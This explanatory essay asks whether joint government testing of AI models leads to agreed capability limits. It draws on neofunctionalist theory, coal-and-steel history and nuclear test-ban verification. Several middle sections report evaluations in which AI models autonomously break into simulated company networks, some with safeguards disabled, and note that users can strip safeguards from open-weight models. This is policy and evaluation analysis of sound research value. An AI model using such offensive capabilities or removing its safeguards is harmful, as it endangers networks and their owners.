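# Does joint AI testing lead to agreed limits on AI capabilities?

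## Functional spillover and the basic terms of AI testing

In joint AI testing, bodies from more than one country or company plan or carry out tests of an AI model together. Governments do this work through AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping a user make a weapon or break into a computer network. Suppose two governments make an agreement that covers only joint testing. Their testers cannot start until a developer hands over the model, and the developer may prefer to wait until after release. The two teams may ask the model the same questions and get different results because one team tried harder. Neither government has promised to act if both teams conclude that the model is dangerous.

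Joint testing may eventually lead the two governments to agree on a limit on AI capabilities, or they may test together for years without accepting any other constraints. The idea that cooperation on one task leads to cooperation on others comes from political science. Scholars developed it in the 1950s and 1960s to explain why six West European states that had pooled their coal and steel industries went on to pool much more.

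### How one shared task leads to another

The theory is called neofunctionalism, and its founding book is Ernst Haas's *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). Haas studied the European Coal and Steel Community, in which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg placed both industries under a common executive, the High Authority. He saw an "expansive logic of sector integration" at work there. In *Neofunctionalism*, Niemann and Schmitter (2009) explain that this phrase means some sectors depend on each other so closely that states cannot run one of them jointly and leave the rest to national policy. The general form of the claim, called functional spillover, is that cooperation on one task creates problems that can be solved only by cooperating on further tasks.

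Five years later, Leon Lindberg put it more formally in his work on the European Economic Community. *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* (Rosamond 2005) quotes his wording, in which an action tied to some goal produces a situation where "the original goal can be assured only by taking further actions", and those actions produce a fresh need for more. Given the word "only", a functional linkage exists between two tasks when the goal of the first cannot be reached unless the second is also done. It is not enough that the tasks involve the same officials or that one makes the other easier.

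That standard is demanding. *Crises and opportunities* (Pan, 2015), a dissertation on the European Union after the 2008 financial crisis, reports Niemann's procedure for checking whether it is met. The analyst names the original goal, then shows that it depends on another issue and that reaching it requires action on that issue. The link is strong if the goal is very important and there is no other way to reach it. If there is another way, governments can take a substitute step, an easier action that relieves the pressure without the further agreement, and Lindberg's chain ends there.

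### Coal, steel and the price of a railway journey

The usual example concerns transport. The six governments agreed by treaty to abolish tariffs, quotas and other national restrictions on trade in coal and steel. But the railways had barriers of their own, which Kohnstamm (1957), the High Authority's secretary, described in *The European Coal and Steel Community*. Railways charged less per kilometre the longer a journey went on. When a train crossed a border, they treated the rest of the trip as a new journey, so the rate jumped back to its maximum and the shipper paid terminal charges again, even if the train had not stopped.

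In a hypothetical example, a railway charges 10 francs a kilometre for the first 100 kilometres and 6 francs after that, so a wagon travelling 200 kilometres inside one country costs 1,600 francs. If there is a border halfway, the higher rate applies again on the other side and the same trip costs 2,000 francs, before terminal charges. A steelworks could therefore pay less for coal from a distant domestic mine than from one just across the border, even if tariffs had been abolished. The common market could not work as intended until the rates changed.

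The Community introduced international through rates, which counted a cross-border trip as one journey, and Kohnstamm reported that coal began to take shorter routes. Mines around Aachen sold more to nearby Belgium and Luxembourg, and the Ruhr sent a smaller share of its coal to southern Germany and a larger share to the Netherlands. River freight raised a similar difficulty because some states regulated rates for internal traffic on the Rhine while international rates went unregulated. In the ECSC's *Agreement concerning freight rates and conditions* (1958), the governments said they were acting because similarly placed consumers might face unjustified differences in freight rates, contrary to the coal and steel treaty, a reason very close to Lindberg's definition of spillover.

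It is also the High Authority's own account of its success. Alter and Steinberg (2007) give a less flattering one in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*. When the members voted in 1953 to end tariffs and quotas on coal, iron ore and scrap, none were protecting those markets, so the barriers that mattered were hidden ones, such as discriminatory railway rates. In their account, these rates persisted as a quiet subsidy to local producers. Governments also rejected a proposed transport community, which would have done for all transport what the treaty did for coal and steel.

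According to Alter and Steinberg's summary, the treaty already required equal transport rates for all steel firms, regardless of nationality. The negotiators had foreseen the linkage and written the remedy into the first agreement. So in the best-known illustration of functional spillover, governments agreed in advance on the narrow rule their market needed, applied it unevenly, and declined to go further. The linkage was real, but it led to much less integration than Haas expected.

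Functional spillover is easily confused with political and cultivated spillover. Political spillover is pressure from national elites, above all business associations, unions and parties, who come to believe that they will get more from joint institutions than from their own governments. Cultivated spillover is pressure from the joint institution's officials, who broker deals and promote new tasks, partly to enlarge their own role. Functional spillover can occur without either kind of pressure. In the passage that Rosamond quotes, Haas held that integration spreads "even in the absence of specific group demands", because civil servants who want a shared sector to function find that they must align their separate policies.

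### Moravcsik's objection

Haas at first thought spillover was more or less automatic. But in the mid-1960s the French president, Charles de Gaulle, nearly paralyzed the Community by withdrawing from its meetings, and by the mid-1970s Haas himself had called his theory obsolete. Neofunctionalists had meanwhile coined terms for cases where spillover failed to occur, including "spill-back" for withdrawing from earlier commitments and "spill-around" for creating separate bodies that governments keep under their own control.

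Moravcsik (2005), in *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy*, sees that growing list as a sign of a flaw in neofunctionalism. No evidence can count against a theory if every advance confirms it and every setback already has a label. He therefore breaks neofunctionalism into separate claims and tests each one. The spillover claim is that governments came to want further integration because earlier integration had consequences they neither intended nor desired. He finds that this happened rarely. Most of the pressure came from outside, from growing trade between industrial countries in the 1950s and 1960s, unstable currencies and mobile capital in the 1970s and 1980s, and the collapse of communism in the 1990s. Governments would have faced these changes even if they had never pooled coal and steel.

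Moravcsik's main test is the founding of the European Economic Community between 1955 and 1958, which Haas had explained as spillover from coal and steel. By Haas's reasoning, integration should have spread to neighbouring sectors, and he stressed the plans for nuclear energy and transport, but those plans soon stalled. The project that succeeded was a general customs union, which Jean Monnet, the architect of the coal and steel plan, disliked so much that he urged its sponsors to drop it. Moravcsik attributes the customs union to a post-war shift in trade, in which industrial countries began to exchange manufactures with each other on a large scale. Most of that shift was complete well before the new Community had finished cutting its tariffs, so the Community's cooperation cannot have caused it.

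The common agricultural policy is a different kind of test. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf had argued that overproduction and high subsidies were a trap that governments did not foresee and could not escape. Moravcsik replies that governments knew what would happen. Experts had recommended lower subsidies, but politicians rejected the advice because voters, particularly in Germany, would not have accepted it.

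Moravcsik is a party to this dispute, since he built the main rival theory, in which states bargain over interests that arise independently of earlier integration. He also grants exceptions, notably the European Court of Justice. But Alter and Steinberg's history supports him on outside pressure. When coal fell into crisis in 1959, the High Authority asked the members to declare an emergency, which would have let it act for all of them, and France, Germany and Italy refused. Their refusal was a cut-off, meaning a decision not to take the next step although the pressure for it persisted. Governments agreed to such a declaration only in 1981, for steel, after a worldwide glut and years of expensive national rescue attempts.

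The objection contains two complaints. The more serious is that the pressure came from outside. If it did, earlier cooperation did not cause the next step, and a spillover explanation is wrong. An AI accident that frightens two governments into a new agreement would be an outside shock, even if they were already testing models together. The complaint about foresight is less serious, because one task can require another even when governments know that it does, as the drafters of the coal and steel treaty did. Foresight contradicts only Haas's account of states being drawn along without noticing.

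### The revised claim: pressure that officials find compelling

Niemann and Schmitter, who both worked on revised versions of the theory, give up the idea that spillover is automatic. They write that functional pressures have to be "perceived as compelling". A link between two tasks has an effect only if somebody in office notices it, believes it and acts on it. That is more likely when the original goal is important to the government and when the tie to the second task is strong, or appears strong.

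Their example is the removal of border checks inside the European Union. If people can move freely between member states, each state depends on how the others control their outer borders, issue visas and handle asylum claims, so governments began to cooperate on all of these. Niemann and Schmitter concede that the factual case for this link was weaker than it seemed, because borders had always been porous and abolishing the checks may have changed less than people assumed. Governments and the European Commission accepted the link anyway, repeated it to each other and eventually stopped questioning it, and their belief in it did more to bring about cooperation than the link itself.

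Governments may also decline to take a first step toward cooperation if they foresee where it leads. In the negotiations over the Amsterdam treaty in the 1990s, several governments saw advantages in a common external trade policy for services. But they feared that the Commission would use it to regulate services inside their own countries, and this fear contributed to their refusal. In the 1981 steel emergency, by contrast, governments consented. One reason Alter and Steinberg give is that the coal and steel treaty had a fixed term of fifty years, so any power the governments handed over would lapse with it.

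Niemann's version of the theory also allows for forces that push the other way, such as attachment to sovereignty and the demands of domestic lobbies or coalition partners. This makes it more believable than automatic spillover, but also harder to refute. If an analyst infers that a pressure was compelling because governments gave in to it, the theory becomes circular and Moravcsik's complaint applies again. To avoid this, the analyst needs evidence that officials, before deciding what to do, said on record that the first task would fail without the second.

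In a late comment that Rosamond quotes, Haas also limited the theory's explanatory power to industrialised constitutional democracies with strong parties and interest groups. He counted the failure of integration in Latin America as a successful prediction. Two governments that test AI models together may not both fit that description. Even if they do, they have no equivalent of the High Authority to remind them what they have left undone.

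### The vocabulary of AI testing

Whether a linkage exists in AI testing depends on what the governments have agreed to do, and several of the terms sound similar but mean different things.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It is like a driving test, in which an examiner sets fixed tasks and marks the result, but a pass does not prove that the driver will never crash.

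Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through the wording of their prompts, the tools they supply, the number of attempts they allow and the amount of computing they use. The same model can score higher when testers put in more of this effort, so a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or only that the testers failed to draw it out. If two institutes share their questions but put in different amounts of effort, their scores will not be comparable.

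Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test a model before its release. The findings can then affect whether the model is released and on what terms, whereas testing after release comes too late to inform that decision. Access also varies in depth, since a developer may let testers examine some parts of a model but not others.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government is meant to respond. A capability limit is a commitment not to develop, or not to deploy, systems above a stated level of ability. The same figure can be used for either. If lorries over 40 tonnes may cross a bridge only with an escort and at walking pace, 40 tonnes is a threshold, because exceeding it triggers a response. If lorries over 40 tonnes may not cross at all, it is a limit. Parties can therefore agree on a figure without agreeing on whether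 it is a threshold or a limit. That depends on the consequence clause, the part of a commitment that specifies what must happen once a threshold is crossed.

The response to a crossed threshold is often a mitigation, a measure that reduces the risk from a capability without removing it. A lock on a medicine cabinet, for example, leaves the pills as strong as they were and works as long as the lock holds and the right people have the key. For an AI model, the mitigation may be a filter that blocks certain answers, security against theft of the model, or a rule that only approved customers may use it.

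A developer whose model crosses a threshold keeps its commitment if it then adds the promised filters, but one whose model crosses a limit has broken its commitment, however good its filters are. The distinction is less clear when a consequence clause requires the developer to hold back a model until adequate safeguards are in place. That clause does forbid something, but only temporarily, and the developer can satisfy it without making the model any less capable.

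## The argument step by step, from a shared test to an agreed limit

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects the first institutions that oversee advanced AI to create pressure to close loopholes, align standards and stop free-riding. This resembles Haas's claim about coal and steel. Belfield's route to an international agency starts with evaluations by national institutes, followed by agreed safeguards, then monitoring and, eventually, inspections of data centres. He thinks it may take years or decades.

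Belfield's scheme adds an incentive to that pressure. Only countries with certified rules for advanced AI could import the most advanced chips. That incentive could bring a country into an agreement even if the country had never tested a model with anyone, so its effect would not be functional spillover. How far governments would go under the internal pressure alone depends on what goes wrong if they stop at each step.

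### What each step leaves unsolved

Two governments that give the same model the same test may get different scores if one allows a larger computing budget or switches off the model's safety filters. A shared protocol that fixes those settings in advance would solve this, but other remedies are easier. Each government can publish its settings so that readers can account for them, or one can run the test and the other can accept the result.

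As another remedy, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, recommends in *More compute, more capability* that testers report ability as a curve showing how a model's score rises with its budget. Testers count that budget in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's tests of short hacking tasks, scores kept climbing as the budget grew, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only when given 10 million tokens or more. Two institutes that publish such curves can compare them at any budget both have covered, so they don't need to agree on a single budget.

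Joint testing also raises the question of when testers get the model, which is separate from this sequence. Access before deployment is the most complete option, but governments can also rely on the developer's own results, or test a model between a partial release and a full one. Britain and the United States did the last of these in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, by 27 July. Testing in that gap requires no promise of early access, but the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the two institutes to some of their tests.

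With a protocol in place, both governments get the same score but may still disagree about whether it is alarming. A shared threshold would settle that, but each government could instead keep its own threshold, or the testers could describe in words what the model can do. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, described the model's abilities in words, concluding that Anthropic's model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access.

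Another substitute is to measure training compute, the total amount of calculation used to build a model, instead of ability. Belfield explains that governments use this measure because they often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released. The measure is imperfect because a developer can partly make up for a smaller training run by using more computing when the model works on a task. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs roughly 25 times as much computing when the model is used. It also finds that the gains from this extra computing eventually flatten out, so the best performance still requires a large training run.

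If the two governments agree on a threshold but not on what happens when a model crosses it, neither knows what the other will do. Each can respond under its own law, leave the developer to add filters, or warn the likely victims.

Suppose the governments agree on a consequence that obliges developers to restrict who may use the model. Each government then depends on restrictions inside foreign companies that it cannot inspect. Full verification would solve this problem, but Chinese and Western scientists proposed a lighter alternative in a 2024 statement issued in Venice and reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Each developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument that its system is very unlikely to cause harm, to its own national authority. States would then work toward recognising each other's frameworks. Under mutual recognition, each government takes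 the other regulator's word. The scientists also asked for research into ways for states to check each other's claims.

Inspectors may confirm that a developer installed every promised safeguard but also find that users get around them. The problem is worse if the developer publishes the weights. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, anyone can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Before accepting a capability limit, a government can try better safeguards, confine the model to a few vetted customers, delay the release, or spend money on defending the targets. If none of these works, a government that wants to prevent the harm needs a limit.

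Governments need not take these steps in order. They could agree on a limit first and design the tests afterwards, but then joint testing is very unlikely to have caused the limit.

### Raising a question and forcing an answer

After each of these steps, somebody is likely to ask what comes next, but the testers may not need the answer to continue testing. Two teams that want a combined score must first agree on how much computing the model may use. But they can report that a model breaks into company networks and move on to the next model without anyone deciding what should happen as a result.

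A British test in late 2026 raised a question of this kind. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's computer security authority, told organisations to reassess their risks. The day before, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said AI had reached a "tipping point". The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that he promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency and hoped for a global agreement.

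A dangerous result and a call for an international agreement came within two days of each other. But AISI could carry out its announced plans to test other companies' models and repair the simulated network even if the G20 talks never took place. The advice to organisations addressed the danger without restricting any model, so it was a substitute for an agreed limit.

### How the purpose of the test changes the argument

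Imagine two countries on the same river that install identical water gauges. These are enough if the countries only want to compare readings. If the downstream country wants flood warnings, the upstream country must also call when the water passes a certain mark. Preventing floods may require a limit on how much water the upstream country releases from its dam, unless the downstream country can protect itself with a higher embankment.

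Joint testing works the same way. Governments that want comparable measurements can stop at a protocol or at published curves. For early warning, they need results before release and a duty to report them, perhaps with a threshold so that officials know which results to report, but nobody has to promise to hold a model back. Prevention requires somebody to act on the warning, but it requires a limit only if mitigations and defences fail. An agreement whose purpose is measurement therefore creates no functional linkage to a limit, even if the measurements are alarming.

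Two governments that wanted only measurement may adopt prevention as a goal after seeing a frightening score. Joint testing would then have contributed to the limit by supplying the evidence that changed their minds. But this would not be functional spillover, because Lindberg's definition concerns further action that the original goal requires, and measurement did not require a limit. The case would show that governments learn from joint tests, which is a weaker claim and much easier to believe.

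### Four conditions for a linkage to bind

A government under pressure to take the next step has several ways to avoid it. It can lose interest in the goal, discover that the first task works well enough alone, find a cheaper remedy, or give up the first task. A linkage binds, in the sense that refusing the next step has a real price, when all of these exits are closed:

1. The government still wants the goal of the first task.
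2. The first task cannot reach that goal without the next step.
3. No cheaper substitute would do.
4. Abandoning the first task would be costly.

These four conditions are this reference's own working test. The conditions on the goal, the need for a further step and the lack of a substitute are adapted from Niemann's procedure, as Pan reports it. The condition on abandonment covers the retreats that neofunctionalists called spill-back. Even if all four hold, agreement is not automatic. Officials still have to notice the linkage and believe in it, as Niemann and Schmitter argued. They may also refuse anyway and accept the consequences, which would be a cut-off.

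The substitute condition is hard to meet in AI testing, since even the closest link, from a shared test to a shared protocol, has a substitute in published curves. Joint testing also looks easy to abandon, because two institutes that stop testing together can each go on testing alone. By contrast, steelworks that had arranged their coal supply around the common market would have lost money if the old barriers had returned. Joint testing would be harder to abandon if developers planned their releases around one joint test instead of several national ones, because they would then have a reason to defend it.

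### A threshold of 50% on a 32-step attack

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how much two governments would have to agree on before they could set a meaningful threshold. In one test, The Last Ones, a model attacks a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model later finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

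Suppose the two governments had set a threshold at finishing the range in half of all attempts. The April version finished three of ten attempts and the later version six. With so few attempts, both results are compatible with a true success rate of exactly 50%, so they don't show that the model crossed the threshold between the tests. A model with that rate would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about 17% of the time, and six or more about 38% of the time.

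A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

P(3 or more successes in 10, given the lower rate) = 0.025, so the lower rate is about 7%.

P(3 or fewer successes in 10, given the upper rate) = 0.025, so the upper rate is about 65%.

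The calculation assumes the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The table applies it to both versions of Mythos Preview, to Kimi K3 (which UK AISI and CAISI ran on the same range), and to the two OpenAI models on the harder Zero Energy range. The Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Range | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
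|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Ten attempts are enough to show that Kimi K3's success rate is below 50%, but not to show whether either version of Mythos Preview is above or below that mark. They also do not show that the later version was better at this range. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine of twenty attempts between them, the later version would account for six or more of the nine by chance nearly one time in five. AISI had other grounds for calling the later version stronger, since it also finished a second range that the April version had failed to finish.

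The governments would therefore have to agree on the number of attempts. Nine successes in 30 would be just enough to put a model below the line, whereas with 60 in 100 the lower end of the interval would still be slightly under 50%. Cost is a small obstacle for models at ordinary prices. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with two earlier Anthropic models at about $85, so a hundred runs would cost about $8,500.

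They would also have to decide how to classify a model when the results are uncertain. If a model counts as over the threshold unless the testers can rule that out, both versions of Mythos Preview were over, but if the testers must prove that the rate exceeds 50%, neither was. A government worried about attackers might reject the 50% figure altogether, because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

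The computing budget matters as much as the number of attempts. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so with a cap of 10 million, all of them would have scored zero and passed as safe. In one study, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind The Last Ones, reports no plateau at the budgets tested, whereas MIRI found one in every period it examined. As long as the success rate keeps rising with the budget, any cap understates what a model could do with more tokens. A cap that seems generous when the governments sign may also look small a few years later, once tokens have become cheaper.

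Finally, someone has to decide whether a test was fair. The Zero Energy scores are far above 50%, so sample size is no longer a problem. But a setup error gave both models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. A developer could argue that the test was invalid. AISI called the results a floor because the models might do better with more help or larger budgets. As long as a score is only used in a report, the testers can publish it along with the test's defects, as AISI did. If a release depended on the score, the parties would need a judge whose decision they had agreed to accept. A government can avoid needing one by attaching no consequence to the score.

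### The pressure to include rivals

Even if two governments overcome these obstacles and ban the release of any model above the threshold, their limit prevents attacks only if attackers cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere. If companies in a third country reach the same level within months, the limit will not achieve its purpose unless that country joins.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the underlying problem, then argues that the usual response to it is wrong. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system at least as able as the best people at every intellectual task. In the view the paper criticises, two states get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race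 and get 2 when they could have had 3. A state that accepts a limit alone risks the worst result, so it has reason to demand that its rival accept the limit too and that there be a way to check compliance.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is also dangerous for the state that wins, and that it makes the rival more likely to race. They concede that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. If they are right, a state that holds back alone loses less than the table implies. Its restraint still does not stop an attacker from using the rival's model.

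In July 2026, AISI estimated how soon rivals catch up in cyber ability by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two leading Chinese models performed like the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June, matched the leading models of February on short hacking tasks. On the range The Last Ones, it got as far as a model from the previous November. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but it did worse on The Last Ones than the 4 to 7 month estimate suggests, falling below a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it was released.

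The estimate has other weaknesses. AISI had few ranges, and it could not tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long task. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full ability, so it may have underrated them slightly. The study covers only cyber ability. It compared the Chinese models with closed models released up to February 2026, before the large jump by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

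Later results show that rivals can follow quickly and still remain well behind. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It also gained full control of the target program in none of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading models succeeded in about 20. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's next model could build complete attacks by itself, five months after Mythos Preview was announced. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, found a similar lag for the same model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

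On these numbers, a limit that bound only the leading country would delay attackers by roughly half a year. This estimate assumes the followers would keep their pace, but the studies measured that pace only while the leaders were also advancing. If followers learn from the leaders' models, they might slow once the leaders stopped.

Because the lag is short, a government that wants a limit has good reason to include China, but a sceptical government has a reason not to bother with limits. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar models. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* read their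 appeal as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users. A government that accepts this reading will put its money into defence, which it can do without anyone else's consent.

Moravcsik's objection also applies here. Chinese companies would have caught up at the same speed even if no two governments had tested a model together. Joint tests can measure the lag and make it harder to ignore, but the pressure to include rivals comes from competition between developers and would exist without the tests.

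## How joint measurement served nuclear test limits, 1958–1996

From 1958 to 1996 American and Soviet scientists worked together, on and off, on ways to measure nuclear explosions, and over the same years their governments accepted a series of limits on testing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as technical cooperation between rivals that helped arms control. The history supports hopes for joint AI testing only if the measurement work helped bring about the limits, rather than just helping governments verify compliance with limits they had already chosen.

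### The Geneva Conference of Experts, 1958

Radioactive fallout made a test ban a public cause. In 1954 debris from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one man died. By 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban, but the Soviet Union wanted to stop testing before a control system was set up, and the United States wanted the system first. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. President Eisenhower replied by proposing a meeting of technical experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first rejected the proposal because he thought a ban was a political matter.

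Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, trace part of the later trouble to one ambiguous sentence, in which Eisenhower called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow, but the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

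The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, reports that the Soviets spent the first two days pressing the West to agree in advance that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. The Western delegates insisted on a purely technical agenda. The Soviets asked for a day's delay, apparently to get instructions, and then gave way.

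Explosions in the air or the ocean gave the experts little difficulty, because they produce sound waves, radio signals or debris that instruments can pick up far away. A deep underground explosion produces only seismic waves, and so does an earthquake. The experts accepted one way of telling them apart. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake makes it first move down at some stations. They had data from a single contained underground explosion, the American test Rainier of September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15.)

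The number of monitoring posts depended on the smallest explosion the system had to identify. The Soviets proposed about 100 posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650. The experts settled on a British design that would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more, using 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Scoville considered this a large Soviet concession because it meant 15 to 20 posts inside the Soviet Union, each with 30 or more staff.

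Even with this system, 20 to 100 suspicious events a year would need inspection on the ground. The experts agreed on inspections in principle but not on who would order them. The West wanted every unidentified event to trigger an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations and offered to suspend American tests for a year once they began. All three nuclear powers rushed through large test series before the talks opened on 31 October. The moratorium that followed lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing at the start of September 1961.

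### How new data reopened the dispute

In October 1958, just before the talks, the United States conducted another series of nuclear tests in Nevada, Hardtack II. In January 1959 its chief delegate told his Soviet counterpart that the results were discouraging. The Geneva system would identify 90% of events only from about 20 kilotons upward, and it would need far more posts to do so down to five kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that seismologists knew by the early 1970s that the true figure was approximately zero.

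The Soviets refused to consider the Hardtack data, saying the instruments were not the ones the conference had specified. They also objected, with better reason, that only two of the explosions had produced usable signals, and that fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded them were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The Americans averaged the readings from all of these stations, but the Soviets wanted to leave out those roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the explosions, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. Including those stations lowered the estimated magnitudes of the explosions. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, a lower estimate meant that many more earthquakes could be mistaken for a bomb.

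The Americans then introduced a theory that a country could hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which would make the signal up to 300 times weaker. An American panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to cheat. A second group of experts met late in 1959 to settle these questions but could not agree on a joint statement, so the American, British and Soviet delegations each attached their own.

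In 1960 the two sides nevertheless came close to agreeing on a threshold. The United States proposed to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, and the Soviets accepted that figure on condition of a moratorium on smaller tests. But they could not agree on how many inspections to allow in the Soviet Union each year. In 1961 the Americans wanted twenty and the Soviets offered three. By early 1963 the Americans had come down to eight to ten, but the Soviets were offering two or three.

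The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but avoided the verification problem by leaving out underground tests. After five years of argument about control posts, the treaty had no verification provisions, and each side relied on its own instruments. The condition about substitutes, one of the four for a binding linkage, failed because a partial ban dealt with most of the fallout without inspections. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

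The experts' work still influenced what the treaty covered. The treaty left out underground testing, the one area where the experts had failed to convince the politicians. Richards and Zavales say the perceived weakness of seismology "helped strongly" to prevent a complete ban. They add that Congress would probably have rejected a complete ban even if the two leaders had agreed on a number of inspections. By the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had asked of them in 1963, but this did not lead to a complete ban either.

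### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974

Work on the next limit began in March 1974, when the foreign ministers agreed in principle to ban explosions above some yield. Both governments wanted a treaty ready for President Nixon's visit to Moscow that summer. Ifft, deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the delegation went to Moscow for "a few days" of technical discussions and came home five weeks later with a complete treaty. Timerbaev, his Soviet counterpart, describes the same talks in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007). The delegates printed the text on treaty paper with a blank space for the yield limit.

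The leaders set the limit at 150 kilotons on 3 July. There are two conflicting accounts of how they chose it. Timerbaev heard from a former White House official that the American military wanted 600, that the foreign ministers agreed on 200, and that Nixon then persuaded the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to lower it to 150. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that Nixon proposed 100 and that his secretary of state raised it after the Pentagon insisted on 150. In neither account did seismologists choose the figure. Van der Vink and Paine add that foreign stations could have monitored a limit of 75 or 100 kilotons just as readily. They think the leaders chose 150 because it restricted the American weapons programme so little.

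The limit also did not take effect until 1976, and both sides tested large warheads in the meantime. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that the United States had used that time to get the data it needed for its next generation of strategic weapons.

The delay gave negotiators time to close a gap in the 1974 treaty. The Soviet Union was using nuclear explosions to dig canals and put out gas fires, and nobody could tell such an explosion from a weapons test. A country could therefore have evaded the limit by calling its tests peaceful. A second treaty, signed in 1976, applied the same 150-kiloton limit to peaceful explosions and allowed foreign observers at the largest projects. This is functional spillover almost exactly as Lindberg defined it, since the first limit could not achieve its purpose without the second agreement. The negotiators had foreseen this,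 and the 1974 treaty required them to negotiate the second agreement. But the governments had already accepted the first limit before this spillover began.

### Why the yields were in dispute

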